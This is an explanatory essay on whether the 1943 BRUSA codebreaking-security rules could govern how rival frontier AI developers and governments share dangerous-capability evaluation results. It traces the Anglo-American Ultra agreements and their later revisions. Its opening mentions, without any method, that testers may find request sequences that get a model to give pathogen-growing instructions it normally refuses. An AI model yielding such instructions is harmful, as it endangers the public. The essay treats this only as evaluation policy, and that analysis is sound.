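# Could BRUSA-style security rules govern the sharing of frontier AI evaluation results between rival developers and governments?

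## What was the BRUSA agreement, and why compare it with AI test results?

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models test whether those models could help someone cause severe harm, such as by breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Some of the results are too dangerous to publish. For example, a tester might find a sequence of requests that gets a model to give working instructions for growing a pathogen, which it would normally refuse to do. Other developers have good reason to ask for that sequence, since their own models may have the same weakness. So does a government that must decide whether to buy the model, restrict it or warn anyone about it. Someone has to decide who may see the finding, in how much detail, and what they may do with it afterwards.

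Britain and the United States faced a similar problem in the Second World War. Britain's codebreaking organisation, the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), could read a great deal of Germany's enciphered radio traffic. Commanders in the field needed this intelligence, but one careless use could have alerted the Germans and ended the supply. On 17 May 1943, GC&CS and the US War Department, which ran the American army and its air forces, signed an agreement now usually called BRUSA (for Britain and the USA). It set common rules for handling the intelligence and gave each side's officers a place in the other's organisation. Could similar rules govern the sharing of results from dangerous AI tests among competing companies and the governments that oversee them or buy from them?

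### The terms on both sides

Germany's armed forces enciphered many of their messages on Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution of letters with every keystroke. At Bletchley Park, north of London, GC&CS found the Enigma settings with the help of bombes, machines that tested wheel positions against a guessed part of the original message. In 1943, intelligence from breaking high-grade ciphers was officially called Special Intelligence. Its common name became Ultra, at first a British prefix for messages that carried it.

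Both countries kept Ultra in what intelligence services now call a compartment: a body of secret information open only to named people approved for it, whatever their general security clearance. A person enters through indoctrination, which in this trade means a briefing on the secret source and its rules, after which their name goes on the access list. Need to know applies inside the compartment as well, so that a person receives an item only if their duties require it. Originator control limits what recipients do next, since whoever supplied the information must consent before anyone passes it on or lowers its classification. A liaison officer is a member of one organisation stationed inside another to see its material and select what to send home. Sometimes people outside the compartment have to act on a secret. They can get a sanitised notice, a message that tells them what to do without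 revealing the source or details of the finding behind it. ("Install this patch tonight", with no word on who found the hole or how, would be one.)

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and a dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. An evaluation result includes the scores, transcripts of what the model did, the testers' methods, any weaknesses they found and their overall judgement. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, run others.

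Three British–American agreements have been called BRUSA, and the model for AI results is the wartime one of 1943. The name does not appear in the text that the War Department (1943) approved, and historians often call that document the Travis–Strong agreement after the two men who signed it. It covered the communications of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services, and on the American side it bound only the War Department. In January 1944 GC&CS and the US Navy made their own BRUSA agreement. Benson (1997), in *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II*, describes it, from the American side, as an agreement about communications more than policy. On 5 March 1946 the two countries signed a much wider agreement on communications intelligence. The *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the present American codebreaking service, calls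 it "BRUSA (now known as UKUSA)" and lists it separately from the 1943 text. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) describes the 1946 agreement as still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation.

### An exchange with conditions

Britain and the United States were wartime allies, but they did not trust each other much about codes, so their rules may be useful to companies that distrust each other. The trouble began before the United States entered the war.

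In September 1940 General George Strong, in London with a US military mission, proposed that the two countries exchange what they knew about German, Italian and Japanese codes. According to Benson's *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*, two Army and two Navy officers sailed for Britain early in 1941 with two machines for reading Purple, Japan's high-level diplomatic cipher, which Army codebreakers had solved only months before. Their British hosts had orders to keep them away from Enigma.

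Colonel John Tiltman, one of GC&CS's leading codebreakers, looked after the visitors. In NSA's *Interview with Tiltman* (1978), he recalled telling Stewart Menzies, who headed both the British Secret Service and GC&CS, that no collaboration could succeed while about a quarter of the office was closed to them. Menzies agreed to open it if the visitors signed a document listing everyone they would tell in Washington and reported any further spread of the secret. They were junior officers who could not consult their superiors, and they signed after Tiltman left them alone for about an hour and a half to decide. Tiltman said the wording "caused a lot of trouble later".

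Captain Abraham Sinkov, the senior Army visitor, could tell only two generals and William Friedman, the Army's chief cryptanalyst. The British handed over no documents on how they broke Enigma and allowed no written notes about it, and Benson judges that the briefing was too thin for the Americans to have broken Enigma themselves. A later official account, NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021), says the visitors could take whatever notes they wanted. Given the signed list, Benson's version is more believable, at least for Enigma. Strong, who had proposed the exchange, was not on Sinkov's list. By the end of 1942 he headed Army intelligence, and he did not think Britain had given fair value for the Purple machine.

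### The refusal of Alan Turing

In 1942 the British and Americans quarrelled over access to a speech scrambler, a machine for making telephone calls unintelligible to eavesdroppers, which Bell Telephone Laboratories was testing. The Americans had refused to show it to Alan Turing, the mathematician behind the logic of the British bombes, who was in the United States on a scientific mission. On 2 December Field Marshal Sir John Dill, who represented the British chiefs of staff in Washington, wrote to General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asking him to lift the ban.

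Benson follows the correspondence almost day by day, and much of it shows confusion. The British had sent their request to the Signal Corps instead of Strong's staff. Colonel Carter Clarke, head of the Special Branch that handled decrypts for Army intelligence, was suspicious of this route, and Strong wanted to protest against "back door" methods. Neither ally knew who was in charge on the other side. As late as January, Captain Edward Hastings, GC&CS's representative in Washington, reported that he had finally convinced Strong that Menzies was not Britain's director of military intelligence.

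Marshall replied to Dill on 9 December that the British restricted the Americans in much the same way, since the two countries did not exchange information on such "ultra-secret developments". Dill answered that this had "horrified" him, that he had taken action, and that now "we hide nothing". Clarke did not believe it and listed what he thought Britain was withholding: German army field traffic, the messages of German secret agents, material on "Slavic" nations, and details of the "high-speed analyses", meaning the bombe. Marshall sent Dill the list on 23 December.

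The British answered each item. They wrote that American officers had seen the bombes, and that the US Army had not mentioned until that same December that it was working on one too. Several American soldiers were already at Bletchley Park working on German army traffic. The British conceded that they might have withheld some of the agents' messages before the Allied landings in North Africa, but said they no longer did. On the Slavic material, they said Britain had stopped intercepting Russian military traffic after Germany invaded Russia. Benson notes, however, that the British resumed part of the Russian work during 1943 and did not share it.

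On 6 January Marshall refused Turing again. He added that he and Strong, his intelligence chief, agreed that Britain should release no more detailed material than it already did, because handing it over increased the danger. Strong had been demanding the opposite for weeks. Benson finds the reversal "impossible to understand" and concludes that Marshall, busy with other things, had misunderstood Strong.

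Dill replied the next day. "We are prepared to show your people everything in England," he wrote, but Britain reserved the right to refuse American "exploitation" of vitally secret traffic where the interest was chiefly British, unless it was satisfied that the Americans needed to do it. Exploiting traffic meant breaking and reading it oneself, instead of receiving what somebody else had read. So "we hide nothing" meant that the Americans could see everything in England, but not that they could do the work at home, which was what the US Army most wanted. The British had already accepted American work on German submarine Enigma, after the US Navy told them that it would go ahead on its own.

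Marshall left for the Casablanca conference on 9 January, and the same day his deputy, General Joseph McNarney, gave orders to let Turing in.

Dermot Turing, in *The American Army Bombe*, suspects that the scrambler was never the real issue. The Army was building its own bombe at Bell Laboratories, after giving assurances that it did not intend to build any. The machine used telephone relays instead of the British machine's rotating drums, which made it adaptable to other ciphers, conceivably including American ones. He suggests that the Army was covering up an awkward change of policy and protecting a technical lead. He finds this explanation more convincing, but has no document that states the motive. The timing partly supports him. Tiltman told London on 5 January that he had learned of the new bombe only the day before, the same day the Army cleared him and Alan Turing to inspect it.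 Dermot Turing also writes that the obstacles vanished within two days of a single British hint at cutting the Americans out. Alan Turing saw the speech equipment later that month and the Army's bombe on 5 February.

### Threats on both sides

Around New Year, in the middle of the quarrel, Tiltman made the suggestion that eventually ended it. On his own initiative, he told Strong that the best way to meet the Army's needs would be to accredit to GC&CS an American officer who would receive all its communications intelligence there. Strong accepted and planned to send an officer to study the plan. But on 4 January Commander Edward Travis, who ran the military side of GC&CS, wired that the director did not approve. Hastings had to warn Menzies that Strong was the "kingpin" of American policy and that GC&CS had better welcome his envoy.

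Having an officer at Bletchley Park would still not have given the Army any messages for its new machines to work on. On 8 February Friedman reported that the machines would be in place by 1 April at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. They needed a large supply of German messages, and the Army's own listening stations were too far from Germany to collect enough. Only Britain could supply the messages and the special techniques for attacking them, so Strong asked for both.

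His deputy, Brigadier General Hayes Kroner, pressed the request in London without success. The British refused to allow anyone to exploit Enigma outside the United Kingdom because of the danger to security, and they relied heavily on Marshall's letter of 6 January, which seemed to agree with them. Kroner had never heard of the letter, in which his own chief of staff had apparently conceded the point two months earlier.

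On 7 March the British chiefs of staff sent Dill their terms as a joint regulation. Britain would keep control of German ciphers, apart from the naval Enigma, and recipients in both countries would follow the same security rules. Ten days later the War Department was studying the effects of ending all exchanges of traffic with Britain. It also asked whether its units in North Africa could intercept enough Enigma messages to do without the British, and they could not. Hastings implied that Britain would break off the exchange if the Americans rejected the terms, and he made it known that he had a low opinion of Purple and of the Army's codebreakers.

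It is hard to tell how far Hastings spoke for London. In *Turing and origins of UKUSA*, a mailing-list message, Mohammed (2012) passes on another reader's notes from the American files. According to the message, Army officers thought the threat was a bluff and advised calling it, and the corresponding British papers had not been released.

Colonel Preston Corderman, who ran Arlington Hall, wrote the first serious counterproposal on 3 April. He kept most of the British definitions and emphasis on security but changed who did the work. All the centres would cooperate in exploiting all the traffic, with "a full, free, and frank interchange" of raw messages, technical data and solutions. Lieutenant Colonel Telford Taylor of Special Branch liked the plan but thought it needed some compromise. His revision of 5 April left the German machine ciphers largely to Britain and several Japanese systems,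 including Purple, primarily to the US Army. The two sides would exchange material, and Arlington Hall could add to the British effort and stand in if it was interrupted.

During the 1943 quarrel, Taylor also advised Clarke to drop the idea of a break, because neither country's chiefs of staff would tolerate one while they were running a war together. The comparison with AI companies is weakest here, because rival developers have no common superior unless a government decides to act as one. Without a law or contract, any of them could stop sharing at any time.

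Taylor's advice did not calm tempers. Strong took the counterproposal to Marshall on 12 April and presented the American view to the secretary of the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British-American command, on 19 April. The memorandum he addressed to the secretary the next day is so harsh that Benson wonders whether Strong ever sent it.

### Who negotiated the agreement

Travis travelled to Washington, where he and Corderman had worked out most of the agreement's details by 16 May, and he and Strong signed it on 17 May. A common account says that Taylor, Friedman and Colonel Alfred McCormack, who was Clarke's deputy, negotiated it for the Americans at Bletchley Park, but the dates alone make that unlikely. The three arrived in Britain on 25 April, and McCormack and Friedman stayed until 13 June. When the agreement was signed, the visitors were still in England, cabling home long descriptions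 of how GC&CS operated.

According to Benson, McCormack had no authority to make general agreements for the War Department. He and his companions had gone to learn everything they could about British codebreaking, which also tested in practice Dill's assurance that Britain hid nothing. The common account is partly right. McCormack seems to have reached a verbal understanding with Alastair Denniston, who ran the diplomatic side of GC&CS, about how the two countries might divide their efforts. Taylor did shape the agreement, but he did so at his desk in Washington, about three weeks before he reached England.

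British approval was quick. By 22 May Dill had shown the text to Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, and Brooke had approved it and left the remaining arrangements to the technical staff. Strong, for reasons that Benson could not discover, did not send it up to Marshall's office until 10 June, and the War Department approved it on 15 June. (Hence the date of 10 June that the agreement carries in NSA's list of declassified texts.)

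### What each side wanted

The British were afraid of losing the source. If the Germans suspected in one theatre of war that someone was reading their ciphers, they would change them in every theatre, and a second centre for breaking Enigma was one more place from which the secret could leak. The text that the War Department accepted opens with this reasoning, so the Americans conceded the principle. Economy was another reason. Denniston had hoped since 1941 that the Americans would concentrate on Japanese communications, and he repeated this to McCormack in May 1943. Keeping the German work in Britain also had an unstated advantage for London, because it would give the British a large say in what the Americans saw of it.

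The US Army wanted Enigma intelligence in Washington. General Eisenhower's headquarters in Algiers was already receiving it over a special link from Bletchley Park, but the War Department had never had a German military Enigma message of its own. The Army also wanted to learn how to produce such intelligence, and Friedman had respectable reasons. In a September 1942 memorandum that Dermot Turing quotes, he pointed out that the British Enigma machinery stood in three buildings and that "a few well-placed bombs" would stop all work on solving Enigma messages. The German army and air force might also add a fourth wheel to their machines, which the existing British bombes could not handle. In February he added that Japan might adopt Enigma and that American codebreakers needed the practice for later operations.

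The Army also had a longer-term aim, which its officers stated openly among themselves. "What we ultimately want is independence," Taylor wrote in his memorandum of 5 April. When Strong recommended the agreement to his superiors in June, he said it would meet the Army's immediate needs and also provide "the experience required for achieving independence in this field". The Army was joining the partnership partly so that it could later depend less on its partner, and an AI company might join a sharing scheme for the same reason.

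NSA's official history gives a milder account. It says only a few officers on both sides were seriously dissatisfied during the war, and it credits the survival of the cooperation to leaders who found it in their national interest and to codebreakers who got on well. That explanation for its survival is persuasive. Tiltman kept looking for ways to settle the dispute while his superiors refused to move, and Friedman had been the first to try to get Turing into Bell Laboratories. But the claim that only a few officers were dissatisfied fits early 1943 badly, when the dispute had reached the chiefs of staff of both countries and the War Department was working out what it would lose if the cooperation ended.

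Some of the mistrust concerned the Americans' own secrets. McCormack thought the British were realistic and would sooner or later go back to trying to break American codes, possibly before the war ended. In December 1942 Tiltman and his colleagues had sensibly advised the Army to involve codebreakers from the start whenever it developed a new cipher machine or scrambler, so they could point out weaknesses while there was still time to fix them. An American memorandum of 17 December, quoted in Mohammed's message, dismissed this advice as "merely another attempt to gain access to technical information on our cipher machines".

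## What did the BRUSA rules require?

The May 1943 agreement covered only some enemy messages. It did not cover either country's own cipher machines, so it did not address the Americans' worst suspicion. The text the War Department approved has sixteen numbered paragraphs and two appendices. Appendix A settles who would work on the German machine ciphers, the subject of the quarrel that winter. Appendix B reproduces the security regulations that British forces already followed and contains most of the rules for commanders in the field.

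### Who worked on which ciphers

Each side promised to share everything it learned about finding, identifying and intercepting the signals of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services, and about solving their codes and ciphers. The agreement did not cover messages from neutral countries or from enemy bodies outside the armed services, which the director of GC&CS and the head of US Army intelligence would negotiate later. The Americans took the main responsibility for reading Japanese army and air force ciphers, and the British for German and Italian ones.

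Appendix A gives two reasons, besides the danger of leaks, for keeping work on the German machine ciphers in Britain. The work needed a great many people, and there was no need to do it twice. In return, the War Department would receive all the intelligence it wanted from these ciphers. A US party would go to Britain and find keys itself on British machines, under arrangements to avoid repeating British work. It would hand its decodes to Bletchley Park for correction, translation and distribution, although it could take its own processing as far as it liked. The Americans would research new methods of attack in Washington with British help, and Britain would supply "formulas" for the machines at Arlington Hall (presumably settings for them to test). The Army thus got its practice and some work for its machines, but the British still distributed the finished intelligence from Bletchley Park.

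Appendix A also barred Americans who worked on solving German ciphers in Britain from moving to other posts except for very urgent reasons. The appendix cites British policy without further explanation, but the reason was probably that a person who moved would take the secret to a new place, and a replacement would have to learn it. In 1943 this rule conflicted with the US Army's wish for its people to bring their experience home. Later rules explicitly addressed the danger of capture. The *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* sets the rules of 1946 and 1948 side by side. Under both, nobody who currently received Special Intelligence could go on a wartime mission that risked capture without special authority. The 1948 version added a one-year waiting period for people who had stopped receiving it.

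### Two grades of secret

The agreement divided the intelligence into Special Intelligence A, which the British called simply Special Intelligence, and Special Intelligence B, which they called Y Intelligence. A came from ciphers that the two sides had put in a special category because the ciphers were important and hard to solve. It was mainly of strategic value, and very few of the most senior officers could see it. B came from easier ciphers. It circulated more widely, and commanders could use it tactically, though they had to disguise its source. A cipher could move up from B to A if circumstances changed.

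A message's grade depended on its cipher, not its content. A request for boots got the same protection as a plan of attack if the Germans had encrypted both with Enigma, because a leak of either could reveal that the Allies were reading Enigma.

Paragraph 9 also strongly discouraged officers from mixing A material with other intelligence in a report. If they had no choice, the whole report was graded A and could go only to A's few readers, so an officer who wanted a wide readership had to leave out his best source. Appendix B was stricter and banned any mention of Ultra in any summary, however few people would see it.

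### One message, from Bletchley Park to the pilots

The rules on access, handling and use are easiest to follow through a single fictional message. In July 1943, Bletchley Park decrypts a German air force Enigma signal ordering fighter cover for a supply ship, the *Adler*, which will leave Naples for Messina at four the next morning.

The agreement opened all decodes to American liaison officers at Bletchley Park. They selected the messages and summaries that Army intelligence in Washington or a theatre commander ought to have, which then travelled over existing British channels. However, Appendix A gave the director of GC&CS the final decision on what went to commanders-in-chief in the field. An American liaison officer could therefore read a decode but still need the British director's approval to send it to an American general in the field.

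If the director allows the message to be sent, it leaves Britain with the prefix "Ultra", in a cipher that only authorised recipients can read. Other centres use their own prefixes, such as Delhi's "Sirdar". At General Eisenhower's headquarters in Algiers, the message goes to a special British unit whose commanding officer has direct access to Eisenhower and advises him on security. Because Eisenhower is American, an American officer trained at Bletchley Park also serves with the unit, partly to smooth over "differences in language".

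The air force deals with ships, so the message goes on to the general who commands it. Below the commander-in-chief, normally only generals in charge of whole armies and air forces may receive Ultra. In his headquarters, the message is for him, his personal representative and his senior intelligence and operations staff. They may not show it to anyone else, read it aloud, discuss it or carry it on their persons outside the headquarters.

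Appendix B forbids an attack on a particular sea or land target known from Ultra unless air or land reconnaissance has also taken place. A general who wants to sink the *Adler* must therefore send out a reconnaissance aircraft first, so that a German crew that sees it has an explanation for the bombers that follow. His order to the squadrons must then read like any other, and might direct them to search the coast south of Naples during the morning and attack any shipping they find. It cannot include the ship's name or the precise time, date or place that the decrypt revealed, and if it goes by radio it must be in an authorised cipher. The pilots are told only what they need for the attack, and only details that reconnaissance or some other source could have supplied. The disadvantage is that the squadron commanders cannot tell from the order whether it is based on certain knowledge or a hunch.

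The general's staff burn the message as soon as he has acted on it. Only the commander-in-chief's headquarters may keep records of intelligence based on Ultra. If the general wants to know whether the *Adler* is carrying fuel or ammunition, he has to ask over the special channel in the special cipher.

If fog grounds the reconnaissance aircraft, the general must let the *Adler* sail, because Appendix B forbids risking the source for "a momentary tactical advantage". Attacking the ship could end every Allied command's access to Enigma intelligence. The general might well think the ship worth that risk, so the rules did not leave the decision to him. They made the commander-in-chief personally responsible for obedience, and the special units watched how each command used the intelligence it received.

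The two countries later loosened the requirement for cover. The *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) called for reconnaissance or some other deception "where at all practicable". Under the 1948 rules a commander could attack without cover, but only after a decision that the military advantage clearly outweighed the probable loss of the source.

### Keeping the two sides in step

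Under BRUSA, the British and the Americans promised to follow the same security rules, which the British had written. Everyone who received Special Intelligence A, in either country, accepted the regulations already in force where British forces were fighting. The two sides could change the rules later by mutual agreement. They needed shared rules because carelessness by either side could make both lose the source.

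Paragraph 13 barred either country from lowering the classification of the technical information they exchanged, or of the intelligence that came from it, unless the other agreed. This was a limited form of originator control. The 1943 text has no clause about passing a secret to a third country with its classification intact.

Under paragraph 12, if either side learned that an enemy had compromised one of the other's codes, it had to tell the other everything it knew without delay. The two would then try to agree on what to do, because if a decrypt revealed that the Germans were reading an American code and the Americans replaced it at once, the Germans might wonder how the Americans knew.

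The British director's final say was an exception to this pattern of equal duties. The only ciphers it covered were the German machine ciphers, and the agreement gave no American a similar power over Japanese ones. It also covered "intelligence items (gossip)" that raised security questions, a phrase that Appendix A does not explain. Britain had this veto because it had the source, and the Americans had no arbiter to appeal to if they thought the director was withholding too much. The agreement also set no penalty for breaking any of its rules.

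### The peacetime rules of 1946

In October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, by then head of GC&CS, came to Washington to arrange a peacetime partnership. He negotiated with the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, which oversaw American codebreaking. The board's minutes (1945) record that he proposed complete collaboration in every branch of the work, but with tighter limits than in wartime on who received the results. The security regulations of 26 February 1946, an appendix to the agreement that the two countries signed on 5 March, set out those limits as a system of lists and labels.

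Each country now had to investigate people before indoctrinating them and keep a list of everyone it had indoctrinated, but it did not have to hand over the names. Each told the other which departments and broad categories of people received the intelligence, and roughly how many indoctrinated people each department had. Each partner could therefore see whether the other was giving more people access, without knowing who they were.

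The regulations also gave each type of intelligence a code word, which had to appear on every sheet containing that intelligence. CREAM stood for Special Intelligence, and IVORY for what analysts could learn without reading a message, for example from call signs or the position of a transmitter. An IVORY report that clearly drew on a decrypt became CREAM. The code words were secret too, and nobody could use them in front of people outside the compartment.

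The duty of silence had no end date, and a press report about codebreaking did not release anyone from it. Some wartime practices survived, including one that allowed an official who had not been indoctrinated to receive an item in an emergency. The message had to leave out the names, times and positions in the decrypt, as well as the code words, which would have revealed that the item came from codebreaking.

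The requirement for identical rules loosened over time. In 1943 recipients in both countries followed one text. In 1946 each country could write regulations to suit its own departments, as long as the regulations agreed with the common principles and the other country saw them before they took effect. The *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953) treated the common standards as a minimum.

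The partners found it harder to agree on whether they could keep secrets from each other. Travis had authority from London to arrange total collaboration, and he warned the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board on 1 November 1945 that any exception could only lead to suspicion. Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, the board's chairman, did not think the British could expect total collaboration. The US Navy wanted to be able to keep some codebreaking methods to itself.

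The draft they approved that day, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), treated results and methods differently. A country needed the other's consent to withhold the results of any work. It could withhold a method without consent when its "special interests" required it, but it had to notify the other country and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its importance. The withholding country judged whether its own description was good enough, so the rule offered little protection against bad faith. It was still an improvement on 1942, when the two armies had learned about each other's secrets largely by accident and accusation.

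The partners also gave liaison officers a firmer position. Each country would keep a senior liaison official in the other, normally with unrestricted access to the sections that produced the intelligence, except any that kept general files of collateral material. Collateral was information from other sources that helped the codebreakers or their readers, and it often belonged to somebody else. A partner could pass on collateral with no direct bearing on foreign communications only if the ministry, office or person that had supplied it did not object.

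### Third parties

The 1945 draft also contains the third-party rule that the wartime agreement lacked. Neither country could act with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's prior consent, and neither could reveal to a third party that the agreement existed. Once it had consent, a country could proceed in its own way without disclosing the exact channels it used, but it had to share whatever it obtained. Third parties could receive intelligence only if both countries' boards approved.

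"Third party" meant every person or authority outside the United States, the British Empire and the Dominions, the self-governing countries such as Canada and Australia. The Dominions had not signed the agreement, but they were not third parties, and any Dominion agency that took part had to accept the rules on third parties, security and commercial use. Canada was the most difficult case because the Americans wanted to deal with it directly. The draft let either board approve Canadian recipients. At the November meeting, General Corderman, who had worked out the 1943 agreement with Travis, objected that Canada could then play the United States and Britain off against each other. Travis thought the lines of authority in Canada were too unsettled for a firm rule yet, and the board left the wording as it was.

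The regulations restricted transport routes. Nobody could carry unenciphered CREAM or IVORY by air or overland across territory that neither Britain nor the United States controlled, unless both countries agreed. They also had to agree before anyone took intercepted messages across the territory of the country that had sent them.

### The ban on commercial use

The clause that matters most for AI companies began with an American objection. At the meeting of 15 October 1945, Commodore Thomas Inglis of the US Navy remarked that British codebreakers might be going further into economic matters than their American counterparts, whose board answered only for military and naval work. Because of the way American agencies stood in relation to American business, he said, the board could not accept any procedure that gave Ultra to British commercial concerns through official or semi-official channels.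 The minutes do not spell out the difficulty. Presumably the board could not pass such material to American firms and did not want their British competitors to have it. (The subject stayed sensitive for a long time. In another released copy of the same Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board minutes, the censors blacked out the word "commercial".)

Travis replied that any British work on commercial traffic would be part of a wider effort against future military and political enemies, and that active work on commercial ciphers should require mutual consent. He relied first on trust to prevent commercial misuse, because he thought it contrary to the nature of the partnership for one member to circulate joint results without the other's consent. He also pointed out that the Americans had a remedy if that trust failed, since either side could end the agreement at any time.

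The negotiators wrote a firmer rule into the draft of 1 November. Under paragraph 9, neither country could give the intelligence to anyone, inside or outside government, who would exploit it commercially, unless it had notified the other country and obtained its consent in each instance. The board approved this without recorded debate.

Paragraph 15 of the February 1946 regulations goes much further than the draft. It has no exception for consent, and the ban applies "never under any circumstances and in any form". The draft had covered people who *would* exploit the intelligence, whereas paragraph 15 covers anyone who *could* use it for commercial competition, gain or advantage, whatever they intend. Even a ministry with no commercial business of its own could not receive the intelligence if such people might reasonably be expected to get it through that ministry, officially or otherwise.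 A trade department on close terms with exporters would have been an obvious case.

It is not clear who wanted the tougher wording. It may have come from the British, who had brought their own proposed security regulations to Washington, even though the Americans had raised the issue. NSA has released versions of the regulations from 22 and 30 January 1946 and also lists a set of draft appendices from 12 February, so the text went through several drafts that winter. The 1948 rules repeat the ban almost word for word.

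The ban limited who could receive the intelligence but not what the two countries could collect. The 1948 rules allowed some unenciphered messages between commercial firms to circulate outside the indoctrinated group, under a lower classification. The partners were evidently reading companies' messages while promising not to share the results with other companies.

If a scheme for AI test results copied paragraph 15 literally, it would exclude every frontier developer, since any of them could use a rival's results to compete. The two governments had a less strict rule for military information in general, much of which was useless unless somebody could manufacture from it. Their security agreement of August 1948, included in the State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, also barred disclosure to third nations without consent. But it limited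 production from the other country's information to military purposes, rather than excluding producers. To protect the originator's commercial interests, it also required the receiving country, while the information stayed classified, to get the originating country's approval before using or disclosing it in a way likely to damage the originator's chance of a patent.

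## How well did the BRUSA rules work in practice?

The 1943 agreement had to get Ultra to the Americans who needed it and stop the Germans from finding out. Sharing began badly, and the War Department did not receive a single German army or air force Enigma message until more than three months after the signing.

### The slow start

Telford Taylor stayed in England as the US Army's representative, without any staff, when McCormack and Friedman went home in June 1943. Hilles, an officer in Taylor's section, wrote in his short 1945 history, *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, that nobody did anything in June or July to start the promised service to Washington. Taylor worked on diplomatic messages, then spent about a month at Bletchley Park learning how Hut 3 turned decrypted German army and air force messages into intelligence reports. Major Seth McKee joined him on 23 August, and four days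 later they cabled the first of these messages to Washington. It showed that Field Marshal Rommel's Army Group B was taking over the German forces in northern Italy.

The service ran into trouble almost at once. The May agreement had left it to British ministries to send Washington the order of battle, meaning which units the enemy had and where. The ministries sent little, in a form the Army's analysts could not use. Nobody had planned for the volume of cables either, and both sides grew irritated. Then General Strong announced a visit, and Taylor was ordered to send nothing more until the British had talked to the general. Taylor got permission to send a few more items by arguing that a sudden stop would create ill feeling around Strong's arrival.

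Early in September Strong, Menzies and others agreed that Taylor could select messages for Washington if he was conservative about it. Soon afterwards Strong changed his mind and accepted Menzies's view that Bletchley Park should send no German army or air force Enigma messages to Washington. He then went home, talked to Carter Clarke, decided he had made a mistake and told Taylor to try to get the arrangement back. This story comes from Hilles, who heard it second-hand because he joined the section only in January 1944. Benson could not trace Strong's reversal in the other records, but he and Hilles describe the same outcome. On 25 September Taylor, Menzies, the British director of military intelligence and the head of Hut 3 made a more specific agreement. Taylor would choose what went to Washington and keep the War Office and the Air Ministry informed, and the ministries would write any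 comments that went beyond plain facts. The cables resumed two days later.

The May text had already given American liaison officers the right to choose items for Washington, but Taylor had to win that right again. He argued that any item important enough to send to a commander abroad was important enough for the staff in Washington, and that only Americans who knew what Washington needed could pick out such items.

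### From two officers to sixty-eight

Taylor's section got the name 3-US in January 1944, when it had grown large enough to need one. Benson counts 43 of its officers in the field and 15 at Bletchley Park or in London by the end of the war. Hilles gives a peak of 68 because he also counts the ten people in the section proper, including two civilian secretaries. Twelve of the other 58 worked inside Hut 3 as advisers alongside their British counterparts.

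The flow of intelligence to Washington also grew slowly. At first Taylor sent little and had to report every item to the ministries, which Hilles remembered as an "almost intolerable burden". The item-by-item reporting ended on 9 September 1944, almost sixteen months after the signing, when Washington began to receive copies of all Hut 3's reports, as the British ministries did. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because both sides had to train people and the cable links had to expand. But Hilles also blames mistrust, and says the two sides at first behaved like "two mongrels who have just met".

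The Army's codebreakers had their own project in Britain, BEECHNUT, which Strong authorised on 9 July 1943. It began work in January 1944 with about 250 officers and enlisted men, in separate units for intercepting messages, running machines and breaking ciphers. By the following summer it was using nine bombes, which Benson says were shipped from the United States. He credits BEECHNUT with a significant part in the attack on Enigma.

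The British had meant to keep one group of decrypts, the "reserved" series, from the Americans. It included messages of the Vatican, the French secret service and the Jewish Agency for Palestine, all politically awkward for London. Clarke and Peter Loxley of the Foreign Office later agreed to share it under special procedures. Benson's conclusion that "cooperation was now complete" is generous, because some items that Hut 3 prepared for the British director of military intelligence still needed individual clearance from the head of Hut 3 before going to Washington, and the British had not shared the Russian work they resumed in 1943.

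Still, 3-US came to do more than pass on messages. Taylor noticed that military facts buried in diplomatic messages were reaching commanders late or not at all, so his section took over sending them to all the Allied headquarters. Its officers also read the signals that Hut 3 was sending to the field and queried their content, priority or addressees. This annoyed people, and the British sometimes refused to change anything, but sometimes they accepted the criticism.

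Sharing more intelligence did not guarantee that anyone would heed it. In August 1944 the Japanese ambassador in Berlin reported a talk with Hitler that pointed to a German offensive in the west. Hilles calls the report the only clear warning of anything like the Ardennes attack that December. Hitler had told the ambassador that the offensive would come in November, and the report's readers did not take it very seriously.

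### Ultra at a field headquarters

Before the war with Japan, American rules for sharing decrypts were so tight that they defeated their purpose. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor found that many senior officials in Washington knew nothing of the most relevant messages. It wanted commanders to receive crucial intelligence together with the best estimate of what it meant. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war review by USCIB, the board that supervised American communications intelligence (COMINT), quotes these findings at length.

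In Europe the Army dealt with the problem by assigning American officers to handle Ultra at each headquarters. General Marshall explained the arrangement to General Eisenhower in a letter of 15 March 1944. British-run special liaison units, like the one in Algiers, delivered Ultra to the headquarters. An American Ultra officer then evaluated it, combined it with other intelligence, briefed the commander and advised him on how to use it without endangering the source. At the Twelfth Army Group, two such officers briefed General Omar Bradley and his senior staff twice a day.

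After the German surrender, these officers wrote reports on their work, and NSA holds a synthesis of those reports. About 28 men had served. Only two were regular soldiers, and the largest group were lawyers. Each worked for the intelligence chief of his headquarters but belonged to the War Department in London. Many valued this independence because it let them enforce security on officers who outranked them. They also needed a cover story to explain their presence, and one man used the title "Russian Liaison".

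The reports describe a real case like the imaginary attack on the *Adler*. Early one morning an Ultra signal revealed a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The staff of a tactical air command ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot came back and reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers already nearby turned to attack them. By evening the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400, some of them tanks.

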